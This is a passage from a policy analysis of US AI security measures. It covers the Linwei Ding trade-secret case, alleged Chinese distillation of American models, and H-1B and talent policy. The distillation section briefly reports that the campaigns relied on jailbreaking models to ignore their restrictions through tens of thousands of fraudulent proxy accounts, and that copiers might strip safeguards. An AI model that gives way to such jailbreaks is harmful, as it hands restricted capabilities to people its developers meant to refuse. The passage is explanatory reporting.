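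The Trump administration kept the aim. In America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended that security agencies work with leading developers to protect their innovations from hackers and insider threats. It also proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, for sharing information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Neither recommendation placed any duties on the developers.

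In December 2025, the U.S. Congress turned part of the task into law. Section 6601 of its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) orders the NSA to write guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), the NSA must identify which parts of the supply chain or development process would most help an adversary that gained access to them. This is close to the list of critical nodes that Biden had requested from ODNI. But the NSA has to publish its guidance, and it decides which companies and researchers receive it, in classified or unclassified form. The section sets no deadline, and companies choose whether to cooperate. Because the section is a statute, it survived Trump's rescission of NSM-25 six months later.

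Section 406 of a Senate version of the intelligence bill would also have moved the counterintelligence centre from ODNI to the FBI, but the final act has no such section. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* directs the FBI to assess the spying risks to commercial spaceports within 60 days of enactment and to send the result to the leadership of every licensed spaceport. The public statement contains no similar instruction for AI laboratories, though its classified annex may contain one.

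When Trump replaced NSM-25 in June 2026, he did give a direct order about intelligence collection. In section 4(e) of NSPM-11, the White House told the director of national intelligence to "prioritize" collection and analysis on foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States. This order has a different target from Biden's. An agency can comply by studying a Chinese laboratory's models without looking for Chinese spies in an American one. (Trump dealt with the protection of American companies separately, by ordering partnerships with those willing to take part.)

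In August 2026, the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote that it had "repeatedly heard that a gap exists" in how the government engages leading AI firms and researchers about counterintelligence risks. This is the best public evidence on threat-sharing, and it came 21 months after the White House announced that agencies would give developers the information they needed. Some briefings may well have taken place in that time, but the committee can see classified work, so its complaint carries weight.

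The committee told the heads of the counterintelligence centre and the FBI's counterintelligence division to draw up a joint strategy for defensive briefings, threat intelligence and two-way exchanges with AI companies, which could volunteer what they knew about break-ins, sabotage and attempts to copy their models. The committee also favoured faster clearances or one-time read-ins for leading developers and researchers, which would remove one of the main obstacles in the engineer's case. Section 701 of its bill would have the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center run a three-year pilot to share intelligence with frontier developers. Together, these measures are a fairly detailed version of the "appropriate Government assistance" that Biden had left undefined.

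### Whether to make laboratory security compulsory

When a laboratory loses its model weights, it suffers a commercial loss and, by the White House's reasoning, the country suffers military and political harm. The company has no financial reason to spend money preventing the harm to the country. The same argument is used to justify regulating pollution, and it is especially strong here if the White House is right, because the harm to others would be large. Competition also discourages security, since a laboratory that restricts its researchers' access to code may fall behind a rival that does not, whereas a common rule would slow them all. Voluntary measures also leave the weakest company exposed, and a foreign intelligence service that wants one frontier model will presumably target the laboratory that is easiest to rob.

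The government already applies this reasoning to companies that hold its own secrets, which must meet security standards as a condition of the work. A frontier laboratory may hold information that officials consider just as valuable, but the rule does not cover it because the laboratory created the information itself, with private money. Some outside groups want to change that in part. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action*, for instance, calls for requiring developers to share documentation about their systems with an information-sharing centre.

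Opponents worry most that researchers who need permission to see each other's work will make slower progress, so measures meant to protect a lead of several months could shrink it. The R Street Institute praised NSM-25 for trying to avoid "self-imposed barriers, such as overregulation and bureaucratic delays". Shaw noted that Republicans had opposed even the mandatory reporting in Biden's 2023 executive order, and he thought that because NSM-25 imposed no duties on companies, its safety provisions had a better chance of surviving under Trump.

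There are also practical objections. A detailed standard could soon be out of date as methods of building AI change. Large companies could absorb the cost of meeting it more easily than new ones. Strict vetting could drive away the foreign researchers Biden was trying to attract in section 3.1. A rule about guarding weights would make no sense for a model whose developer gives the weights away. And a laboratory that faces penalties for poor security has a reason to hide break-ins from the agencies that need to know about them.

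By 2026 some members of Congress wanted binding rules for the largest developers, though mostly on disclosure and audits rather than security. Cybersecurity Dive describes a bipartisan House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their risk assessments and submit to outside audits. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on a related bill called the FRONTIER Act, describes that bill as mainly a "visibility" measure, although it includes an emergency power. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) named model theft among the security risks in a bill on testing models before release. Disclosure and audits would give outsiders a useful view of what a laboratory says it is doing, but a company could truthfully disclose weak security without fixing it.

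The argument about outside damage seems to me to outweigh the practical objections if the rule covers only unreleased weights and secret training methods at the few companies near the frontier. Such a rule would exempt start-ups and open-weight releases, and the companies it covered could afford to comply. The case for a rule covering the whole AI industry is much weaker. Even a narrow rule would depend on the government warning companies about threats, because a laboratory cannot reasonably be expected to stop a foreign intelligence service that the FBI knows about but has not mentioned.

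## Two ways of taking American AI: insider theft and copying through queries

In NSM-25, the White House listed methods that competitors had used to obtain American technology, and two episodes can be used to check that list. In one, a Google software engineer named Linwei Ding (not the political scientist Jeffrey Ding) copied files about the company's AI data centres while preparing to run a start-up in China. In the other, according to OpenAI, Anthropic and the Trump administration, Chinese developers trained their models on the answers of American models. The evidence is uneven because Ding stood trial, while almost everything public about the copying comes from the companies and officials who complain of it.

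### What Linwei Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI supercomputers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). He wrote programs that helped graphics processors (GPUs), chips used to train large models, work efficiently. The job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about the data centres.

From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, he copied that information from Google's documents into a note-taking application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, which helped him escape immediate notice. The government put the total at 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The figure of just over 2,000 pages in Voice of America's *US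 Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) probably covers only the pages that contained trade secrets.

Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. The secrets included the designs of Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, and of its GPU systems. They also included a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Google hoped some of the chip designs would give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors did not accuse Ding of taking model weights.

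In June 2022, within a month of the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing technology company, emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. Ding spent almost five months in China from late October and met investors on Rongshu's behalf, without telling Google. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing clusters of AI chips, work very close to his job at Google. MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up programme, accepted Zhisuan, and an affiliate of the programme bought 7% of the company. That November, Ding sent colleagues a document about Google's computing platform that included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

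### How Google found out

Google had many of the controls an outside regulator might have asked for. It logged file transfers, limited sensitive documents to staff who needed them for work, and restricted network access for employees travelling in China. Its systems also raised an alert if someone's badge and login appeared in different places. Ding had a colleague scan his badge at the office while he was in China, which made it look as if he was at work.

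On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to another personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave. On 8 December he signed an affidavit saying he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files or his two Chinese companies, and Google apparently did not yet review his earlier activity.

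On about 29 December, after learning that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of Zhisuan, Google locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads, more than 19 months after the first one. Prosecutors did not explain how Google learned of the appearance. Camera footage then showed the colleague using Ding's badge.

By then Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home on 6 January and seized his devices. A week later it searched his cloud accounts and found the files. The FBI moved fast once involved, but Google had already identified Ding and reconstructed most of what he had done.

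### What the court decided about benefit to China

When the government announced Ding's arrest in March 2024, officials described a commercial crime. Ismail Ramsey, the federal prosecutor for the district, said Ding had been "secretly working to enrich himself and two companies" based in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In February 2025 prosecutors expanded the charges to seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for each of seven categories of secrets.

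Economic espionage is the theft of trade secrets by someone who intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one. It carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for ordinary trade secret theft. Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated what he did. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria refused, ruling that the statute requires neither. Prosecutors therefore did not have to show that Ding worked for China.

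Prosecutors relied mainly on documents from late 2023 to prove Ding's intent. He had cited Chinese government AI policy in a presentation for potential investors. He had also applied to a talent programme in Shanghai and promised that his product would help China match international computing infrastructure. An internal Zhisuan memo described plans to sell to government agencies and universities.

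The defence argued that the documents were not trade secrets. Lora Krsulich, one of Ding's lawyers, told the jury that being a bad employee "is not a crime" (Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026)). In closing, her colleague Grant Fondo said that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, and that the government was asking jurors to speculate (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)). In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced that he had stolen the secrets "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China".

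Chhabria soon doubted that part of the verdict. In June he rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent (Law360's *USA v. Ding*). Later that month he denied Ding an acquittal or a new trial but put off deciding whether the government had proved intent to benefit China (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)).

The difficulty was that prosecutors had told the jury Ding committed the theft between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards. Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to read the later intent back into the earlier uploads. The government replied that Ding could have had the plan from the start, and that he continued the same crime in December 2023 when he downloaded the files to his own computer. The judge answered that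 prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed this at trial "with a few sentences".

On 20 August, Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions but let the seven theft convictions stand. He described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

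The court has therefore established, subject to appeal, that Ding stole Google's trade secrets. Prosecutors failed to prove that he meant to help the Chinese government when he took them. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains the ruling as a failure to prove that Ding was "working for China", but prosecutors had to prove less than that and still failed. But the ruling depended partly on how they had framed the crime, and Chhabria did not find that Ding was indifferent to state support, which he was openly seeking by late 2023.

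On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives $25,000. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

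The government could also act against his backers without persuading a jury or showing that a foreign state had gained anything. On 19 October, the State Department announced sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three of MiraclePlus's investment vehicles. The sanctions stop Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. They were imposed under a January 2023 law that applies to foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. Voice of America's report on the sanctions mentioned the January espionage verdict but not the August ruling, so its readers would have thought the link to the Chinese state was proven.

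### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate the answers of another, usually stronger, model without copying its weights. The new model gains some of the same abilities because good answers are very useful training material, and the stronger model's developer has already paid to build a model that can produce them. How much carries over depends on which questions the copier asked and how capable its own model already was.

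Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and notes that frontier laboratories use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models for customers. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling its models without permission.

In February 2026, OpenAI wrote to members of the House select committee on China that it had seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil models from OpenAI and other American laboratories, partly through new methods of concealment (Defense One, 2026). On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

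That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look strange for one busy customer. Anthropic would have had to examine many accounts together to see a campaign. According to TechInformed, it described a common technical structure behind clusters of the accounts. A shared structure is good evidence of coordination, but linking the accounts to a particular laboratory is harder when users give false details and hide where they connect from. Outsiders cannot check that link without Anthropic's account records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, though it took some risk by naming them and giving figures.

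On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent agencies a memorandum known as NSTM-4. He wrote that the government had information indicating that foreign entities based mainly in China were distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). He named no company in the memorandum. The campaigns relied on proxy accounts and on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its restrictions (Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026)). Kratsios wrote online that the foreign entities used "tens of thousands of proxies".

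Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) describes this as the first major American response to the industry's complaints. Kratsios said the government would encourage developers to share information, help them detect copying, and look for ways to hold the copiers accountable. The administration also promised to share intelligence with American AI companies, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Executives from OpenAI and Anthropic told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that they had detected such activity from China, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Their agreement makes it more likely that the copying took place, but the companies share a commercial interest in stopping it.

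None of the three companies that Anthropic named had responded publicly when TechInformed published its report. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai presents the American campaign as a new round of technology controls "in the name of distillation" and attributes it to American unease about Chinese progress, especially in open-source models. That may well be part of the motive, and The Next Web pointed out that Kratsios issued his memorandum three weeks before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. But American officials' motives for mentioning the 24,000 accounts have no bearing on whether those accounts existed.

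A better reason for doubt is uncertainty about how much the copiers gained. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The number of exchanges doesn't answer that, because some may have produced useful training material and others may have been ordinary tests of a competitor's product. Kratsios wrote only that distillation could yield products that "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, not that they would be equally capable. He also worried that copiers could remove a model's safeguards. That would matter even if the copy were somewhat worse, since a weaker model without restrictions can be more dangerous than a stronger one that refuses harmful requests.

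In November, Ahmed reported that a crackdown on distillation was putting pressure on Chinese laboratories, which is some evidence that they had depended on distillation. But Ahmed also attributed the pressure to export controls, and nobody has separated the two effects.

### Whether the memorandum's terms fit

The White House's definition of critical technical artifacts could, if read literally, include a large collection of a model's answers. The definition covers information that makes a model's capabilities much cheaper to obtain, and distillation uses such collections for that purpose. But a single answer would not qualify, and the White House did not say how many answers a customer would have to gather before the collection did. Its own examples, such as weights, can be kept private by a developer, whereas a laboratory sells answers to anyone with an account. The more natural reading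 therefore excludes answers, even though they can be used to do some of the damage the definition was meant to prevent.

Ding's files also fit poorly, because chip designs and cluster software help train any model and so are probably too general to count. Biden's instruction to CFIUS was broad enough to cover the files, but CFIUS had no deal to review, since MiraclePlus's affiliate bought a stake in a Shanghai company, not in Google.

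The table compares both cases with the methods that the White House listed in section 3.2.

| Method | Linwei Ding | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Research collaboration | No, though he applied to a Chinese talent programme | No |
| Investment scheme | A Chinese investor funded his Chinese company | No |
| Insider | Yes | No |
| Cyber espionage | No, he used access that Google had given him | Arguable: false accounts and jailbreaking, but no theft of weights |
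| "Gray-zone" methods | No | The closest match |

The White House had described Ding's case well, unsurprisingly, since the government had arrested him seven months before Biden signed the memorandum. Distillation is harder to classify. It has little in common with the coercive laws the White House gave as examples of gray-zone methods, but it fits the broader description by Parrish and colleagues because the legal response to it is unclear. Trump mentioned distillation in NSPM-11.

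Better protection of model weights would have prevented neither case. Google might have caught Ding sooner by searching his older activity when it first questioned him. A laboratory could make distillation harder by checking its customers' identities more strictly, but it would lose some honest customers and sign up new ones more slowly. Officials who ask for such checks to protect the national lead are asking the laboratory to give up revenue for a benefit it would share with its American rivals and the country as a whole.

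### What law covers distillation

Anthropic's most obvious legal claim is breach of contract. It accused the three companies of breaking its terms of service and its regional restrictions, which keep Claude out of certain countries. If it sued, it would have to prove who was behind the accounts and then collect damages from a company whose assets are mostly in China.

Trade secret law is less certain to cover copying through queries. Federal law protects information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and a laboratory sells its model's answers to the public. The law also permits reverse engineering, which is roughly how a distiller would describe its work. A laboratory could reply that the secret is what millions of answers reveal together, and that the copier obtained it by misrepresentation, which the law counts as improper. The argument is respectable, but a prosecutor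 would face much more legal doubt than in Ding's case, where an employee copied confidential documents. A copyright claim would probably be weaker still, because American law protects only works with a human author.

The uncertainty extends to sanctions. The government's power to punish foreign companies such as Zhisuan comes from the U.S. Code's *Imposition of sanctions with respect to theft of trade secrets*, so officials would have to decide that a distiller had taken a trade secret before using it. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced in the House on 15 April 2026, would let them act without that finding. The Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill a week later, the day before Kratsios issued his memorandum. According to Just Security, the bill would require the government to assess attempts to extract models, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions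 on them.

### Who noticed, and how much was taken

Google detected Ding's theft, and prosecutors mentioned no warning from an intelligence agency when they described how. Such a warning could have stayed secret, and someone did tell Google about the Beijing conference or lead it to the information. Still, judging by the public record, the company deserves most of the credit. Google could log Ding's uploads, but its monitoring did not extend to investor meetings in Beijing or applications for public money in Shanghai. American intelligence agencies might have noticed those first if anyone had asked them to look, which was the purpose of the review of intelligence priorities in section 3.2. The FBI searched Ding's home and could arrest him, neither of which Google had the power to do.

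The company has an even greater advantage in detecting distillation, because it runs the model and can see every question. Anthropic publicly reported distillation two months before Kratsios did. He may have had separate intelligence, but his "tens of thousands of proxies" is close to Anthropic's 24,000 accounts, so he may also have relied on what the companies told him. The government can help most with what a single laboratory cannot see, such as whether the same people are querying several American models, or what a Chinese developer does with the answers.

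Neither case shows how much theft there is in total. Ding carelessly advertised his company at a public event while still employed by Google. A more careful insider might never appear in court, so the small number of known cases does not show whether theft is rare or common. Even Google's actual loss is unclear. The Next Web wrote that the material "is still gone", but the FBI seized Ding's devices and the defence said he had passed nothing on. He could have shown files to someone during his visits to China, but the jury could convict him of theft without deciding whether he had.

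Anthropic's figure of 16 million exchanges is larger but an equally poor measure of the total, because it covers only one company's models and the accounts that company identified. To judge how much of China's progress came from distillation, a researcher would need to know which answers the Chinese laboratories used and how well their models would have performed without them. Only the laboratories are likely to have that information.

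## The orders on talent: foreign researchers and government recruits

Despite insider cases like Linwei Ding's, the White House tried in NSM-25 to make it easier for foreign engineers to come to the United States, because it thought the American lead depended on them. It also wanted more AI specialists to work for the government. The orders for these two aims are separate but concern many of the same people.

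### Bringing foreign researchers into the country

In section 3.1(b), the White House called it a "national security priority" to help foreigners highly skilled in AI enter and work in the United States lawfully. It explained that the industry rests "in substantial part" on scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs who had come from abroad.

Biden then told the Departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security to use "all available legal authorities" to bring such people in quickly, with appropriate vetting. The order covered chip designers as well as AI researchers. It created no new visas, because only Congress can do that, but officials have some freedom in applying the existing rules. For example, the O-1 visa for people of "extraordinary ability" has no annual limit, so the government can admit more AI researchers by interpreting that phrase broadly.

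Some of the White House's allies on this question wanted it to go further. *Memos to the President*, published by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, proposed removing the caps on green cards (permanent residence) for exceptional talent where necessary. It cited reports that Chinese recruiters often promised Western technologists three times their salary.

Biden's other order on visas was weaker. The national security adviser had until 22 January 2025 to bring agencies together to "explore" faster processing for applicants who work with sensitive technologies. They were to consider whether the visa offices had enough resources, and whether fewer applicants should need a security advisory opinion.

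### Security advisory opinions and the insider problem

A consular officer who interviews a visa applicant in a sensitive field can ask the State Department for a security advisory opinion. (The term in NSM-25 is "secure advisory opinion", apparently a mistake.) The department sends the applicant's details to other agencies, which search their records, and the officer waits for the answer before issuing a visa. In technology cases, officials mainly check whether the applicant is coming to get around US export controls, which is a legal ground for refusal.

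The wait can be long enough to lose a recruit. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2004 that these checks took 67 days on average for science students and scholars. The State Department added staff and gave its consular officers clearer guidance, and within a year the average had fallen to about 15 days.

Narrowing the criteria that trigger a check would save time for everyone who no longer needed one. But officials in Washington would no longer search the records on those people, even though the White House had named insiders as a threat in section 3.2. A foreign intelligence service that worked out the new criteria could choose recruits who fell outside them.

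But such a check can only find what the agencies already know about someone when they apply. Google hired Ding about three years before he began copying files, and no records search at that point could have found a plan he may not have had yet. Broad criteria also have a security drawback, because analysts who must look at every machine-learning student have less time for the few with ties to a foreign military.

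The State Department's experience in 2004 suggests that more staff would have shortened the wait without reducing the number of checks. Narrower criteria are easier to defend if someone monitors researchers after they arrive. This monitoring falls mostly to employers, and NSM-25 did not require the laboratories to do it.

### The $100,000 visa fee

Employers use the H-1B visa to hire foreign professionals for a few years. Congress limits most companies to a combined 85,000 new H-1B workers a year, and a lottery decides which employers may apply. Universities and many research organisations are exempt.

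On 19 September 2025, Trump signed a proclamation that restricted the entry of new H-1B workers unless the employer paid $100,000 for each (White House, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, 2025). Employers had been paying between $2,000 and $5,000, according to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). The new fee did not apply to renewals, or to foreigners already in the country on student visas.

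Trump justified the fee on national security grounds, though Biden had also cited national security for the opposite policy. The Trump White House wrote that employers had abused the programme to replace Americans with cheaper workers, and that this had "undermined both our economic and national security".

NSM-25 was still in force, so for more than eight months the Departments of State and Homeland Security were under one order to do everything legally possible to bring in AI experts and a newer order to keep some of them out unless their employers paid. The government could have satisfied both by exempting AI researchers, since the proclamation allowed exemptions in the national interest. But official guidance recorded by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project requires that exemptions be "extraordinarily rare" and that the secretary find, among other things, that no American worker is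 available for the job. The International Bar Association's *The H-1B cap season in 2026* (2026) reported that the government had granted none after six months.

#### The litigation

The lawsuits depend largely on whether the payment is a condition of entry or a tax. Congress has given presidents broad power to restrict the entry of foreigners, but not the power to tax.

In December 2025, Judge Beryl Howell in Washington accepted the first description and upheld the $100,000 H-1B fee as within the authority that Congress had delegated, according to Jackson Lewis' *$100K H-1B Fee Case Fast-Tracked in Federal Appeals Court*. The appeals court agreed to hear the case quickly. An immigration lobbyist had predicted that the challengers would win and embarrass a lot of people, but *Trump's $100K H-1B Visa Fee May Be Here to Stay* (Loewenson, 2026) reports that this has not happened so far.

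Twenty states sued in Boston over the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, arguing that the president had exceeded his authority and intruded on Congress's power to tax, according to CUPA-HR (2026), an association of university personnel officers. On 8 June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for them (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026)). Four days later, the University of Michigan International Center (2026) told its foreign staff that his ruling was on hold and the government could again collect the fee for the time being. On 24 July, the appeals court in Boston refused to let the government keep charging the fee during the appeal (Raymond (2026), *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*).

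Trump extended the proclamation in September anyway, to 21 September 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). A separate order called for closer scrutiny of employers accused of laying off Americans while using the programme. By early October a California judge had also thrown out the policies that implement the fee, because the agencies had not followed the required rulemaking procedure (Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*). This ruling rests on a narrower ground than Sorokin's, since an agency can fix a procedural fault by starting again.

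#### What the fee did

Companies submitted 38.5% fewer registrations for the H-1B lottery in March 2026, according to News Times (2026), a Nigerian outlet. Bloomberg Government's *Workers’ H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework* reported that technology firms and others had opted out of hiring workers from abroad, who had made up four in ten new H-1B workers in recent years.

The fee was probably the main cause but not the only one. Registrations had already dropped 26.9% the year before, when there was no fee, and officials attributed that drop to a change meant to stop employers from entering the same person several times (Gujarat Samachar's *US data shows 26.9% drop in H1-B visa registrations*). The job market was also changing.

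Registrations fell, but employers still entered enough workers to fill all 85,000 visa places (Bloomberg Law's *Employers Hit H-1B Worker Cap for Fiscal Year 2027, USCIS Says* (2026)). Of the workers selected, 71.5% had an American master's degree or higher, up from 57% a year earlier, according to the visa agency's figures in News Times. But the government had also changed the lottery that year to give better-paid workers more entries, so the fee cannot explain the whole increase.

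The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery* (2026) tried to separate the effects of the two changes. It used a simulation to estimate what the policies would do to the pool of applications for fiscal year 2024. It first divided the applications by whether the worker was abroad.

| | Worker abroad, fee applies | Worker exempt from the fee |
|---|---|---|
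| Share of all registrations | About 60% | About 40% |
| Master's degree or higher | 11.5% | 63.8% |
| Doctorate | 1.0% | 7.8% |
| Chinese nationals | 2.6% | 21.0% |
| Former holders of student visas | 3.5% | 75.7% |
| Average pay offered | $105,938 | $117,040 |

They then estimated that employers would pay the fee for only 30% to 56% of the workers it covered. That would cut total registrations by 27% to 42%, a range that includes the actual fall of 38.5%. Most of the rise in average pay came from the new lottery. The fee alone could raise or lower pay, depending on how much of it employers recovered through lower wages.

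By March 2026 only 70 employers had paid the fee, according to the International Bar Association. That count is weak evidence of how many companies would pay it for a worker selected in the lottery, because employers had filed that year's capped applications before the fee began and could not file the next year's until April.

None of these figures isolates AI researchers. But the simulation suggests that the fee did not apply to most of the people Biden had in mind, since new foreign doctoral graduates of American universities are usually already in the country on student visas when a laboratory hires them. A frontier laboratory could also afford $100,000 for a researcher it badly wanted from abroad, or apply for an O-1 visa instead. A start-up or a university department would find the fee much harder to pay.

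#### The proposed replacement

In August 2026, the Department of Homeland Security proposed a second fee that would affect AI companies more than the first. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every H-1B application under the annual limit, wherever the worker lives. The department relies on its power to charge for immigration services, not on the president's power over entry, so a court could strike down the proclamation and leave this fee in place.

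The table shows what an employer would owe under each policy if the courts allowed both.

| Hire | Proclamation | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory hires a graduate already in the US on a student visa | Nothing | $103,265 |
| A laboratory hires a researcher living abroad, under the annual limit | $100,000 | $103,265 |
| A university hires a researcher living abroad | $100,000 | Nothing |
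| An employer renews a current worker's visa | Nothing | Nothing |

The department calculated the figure by adding up $8.78 billion in costs across several agencies and dividing by 85,000. About a third of the money would go to the immigration courts, which hear asylum and deportation cases. Another $484 million would go to the State Department, partly for vetting visa applicants. Biden had told officials to consider similar extra resources, but here the employers of the people he wanted to attract would pay for them.

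The department concedes that some employers will object to funding programmes that don't benefit them, but it believes they can afford the fee. It expects a company facing such a fee to choose a foreign worker over a qualified American only when it has no alternative.

Supporters of the first fee can point out that large IT outsourcing firms, which critics had long accused of using the visa for cheap labour, reportedly cut their registrations by 92% (Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026)). If those places went to better-qualified people, the lottery may have become more useful to AI companies.

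Critics respond that the administration is restricting skilled foreign workers in general. In *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Anderson (2026) described the September measures as further limits on businesses that hire skilled foreigners. Companies can also respond by moving jobs abroad. Reuters reported that some of the largest H-1B users, including Google's parent company Alphabet, were expanding in India after changes to how officials screen and process applicants. Work that moves there may still help the company, but it does less for a national lead that depends on people working in the United States.

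The supporters are more persuasive on outsourcing, but the new lottery could have achieved much of the same result without a fee. The proposed rule is harder to defend by their own reasoning, because its charge would apply to the highly educated group that the proclamation had spared.

### Chinese students

For Chinese researchers, student visas matter more than the H-1B fee. In the Penn Wharton Budget Model's data, only 16% of Chinese applicants were subject to the fee, because most already lived in the United States.

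The main restriction on Chinese AI talent dates from May 2020, when Trump barred entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's policy of turning civilian technology to military use. Biden kept the ban, which has no expiry date, so NSM-25 did not open the US to all Chinese AI researchers.

In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or in critical fields. He did not define the fields, but AI would be an obvious one. Within weeks Trump said that Chinese students were welcome as part of a trade deal, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000 of them, about twice the number then enrolled.

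Officials who favour restriction argue that Beijing can put pressure on any Chinese citizen abroad, whatever the person's loyalties, by threatening relatives at home or offering rewards. Their opponents reply that a researcher turned away by the United States may well join a Chinese laboratory. Both claims are plausible, and they support treating different people differently. The 2020 ban is based on where someone trained, which is at least some evidence of risk. A rule based on field of study would cover every Chinese student of machine learning, including those most likely to strengthen American companies.

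Trump's reversal creates its own problem, because a student choosing where to spend five years on a doctorate has to guess what the policy will be when they finish.

### Recruiting for the government

Buchanan had complained that officials understood frontier AI less well than they had understood earlier technologies. One remedy was to hire people who knew the subject. The White House said in section 4.1(b) that the government needed new procedures to attract, hire, develop and keep AI talent for national security work.

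Biden told the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies to revise their hiring and retention policies. They had to identify financial, organisational and security obstacles. They also had to consider scholarships that students repay by working for the government, and programmes to familiarise officials with the AI industry. The order covered specialists in governance and ethics as well as engineers. It had no deadline, and agencies were to act on it "as appropriate" during their regular reviews. A companion order set a deadline of 21 February 2025 for identifying training for existing staff.

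Section 6(b)(iii) ordered the creation of a National Security AI Executive Talent Committee, made up of senior AI officials from whichever agencies in the coordination group wished to join. Its main job was to write the new procedures. It also had to send a representative to the AI and Technology Talent Task Force, which Biden had created under Executive Order 14110. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, two days before the committee was due to be set up.

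#### Pay, clearances and citizenship

The main federal pay scale had a maximum of $195,200 a year in 2025. That is well above the average of $117,040 that employers offered fee-exempt H-1B workers in the Penn Wharton Budget Model's data, so the government can compete for many ordinary programmers, but not for leading researchers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Even if such offers were very rare, as Meta's side maintained, no agency could offer anything close.

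A recruit for classified work also needs a security clearance. In late 2024 a top-secret clearance took about eight months on average, and applicants may have to wait or do unclassified work in the meantime. Biden told agencies to use faster procedures where appropriate. Investigators can take the most urgent cases first, but they still have to interview people who know the applicant and check foreign contacts, and these steps take longer for someone who has studied or worked abroad.

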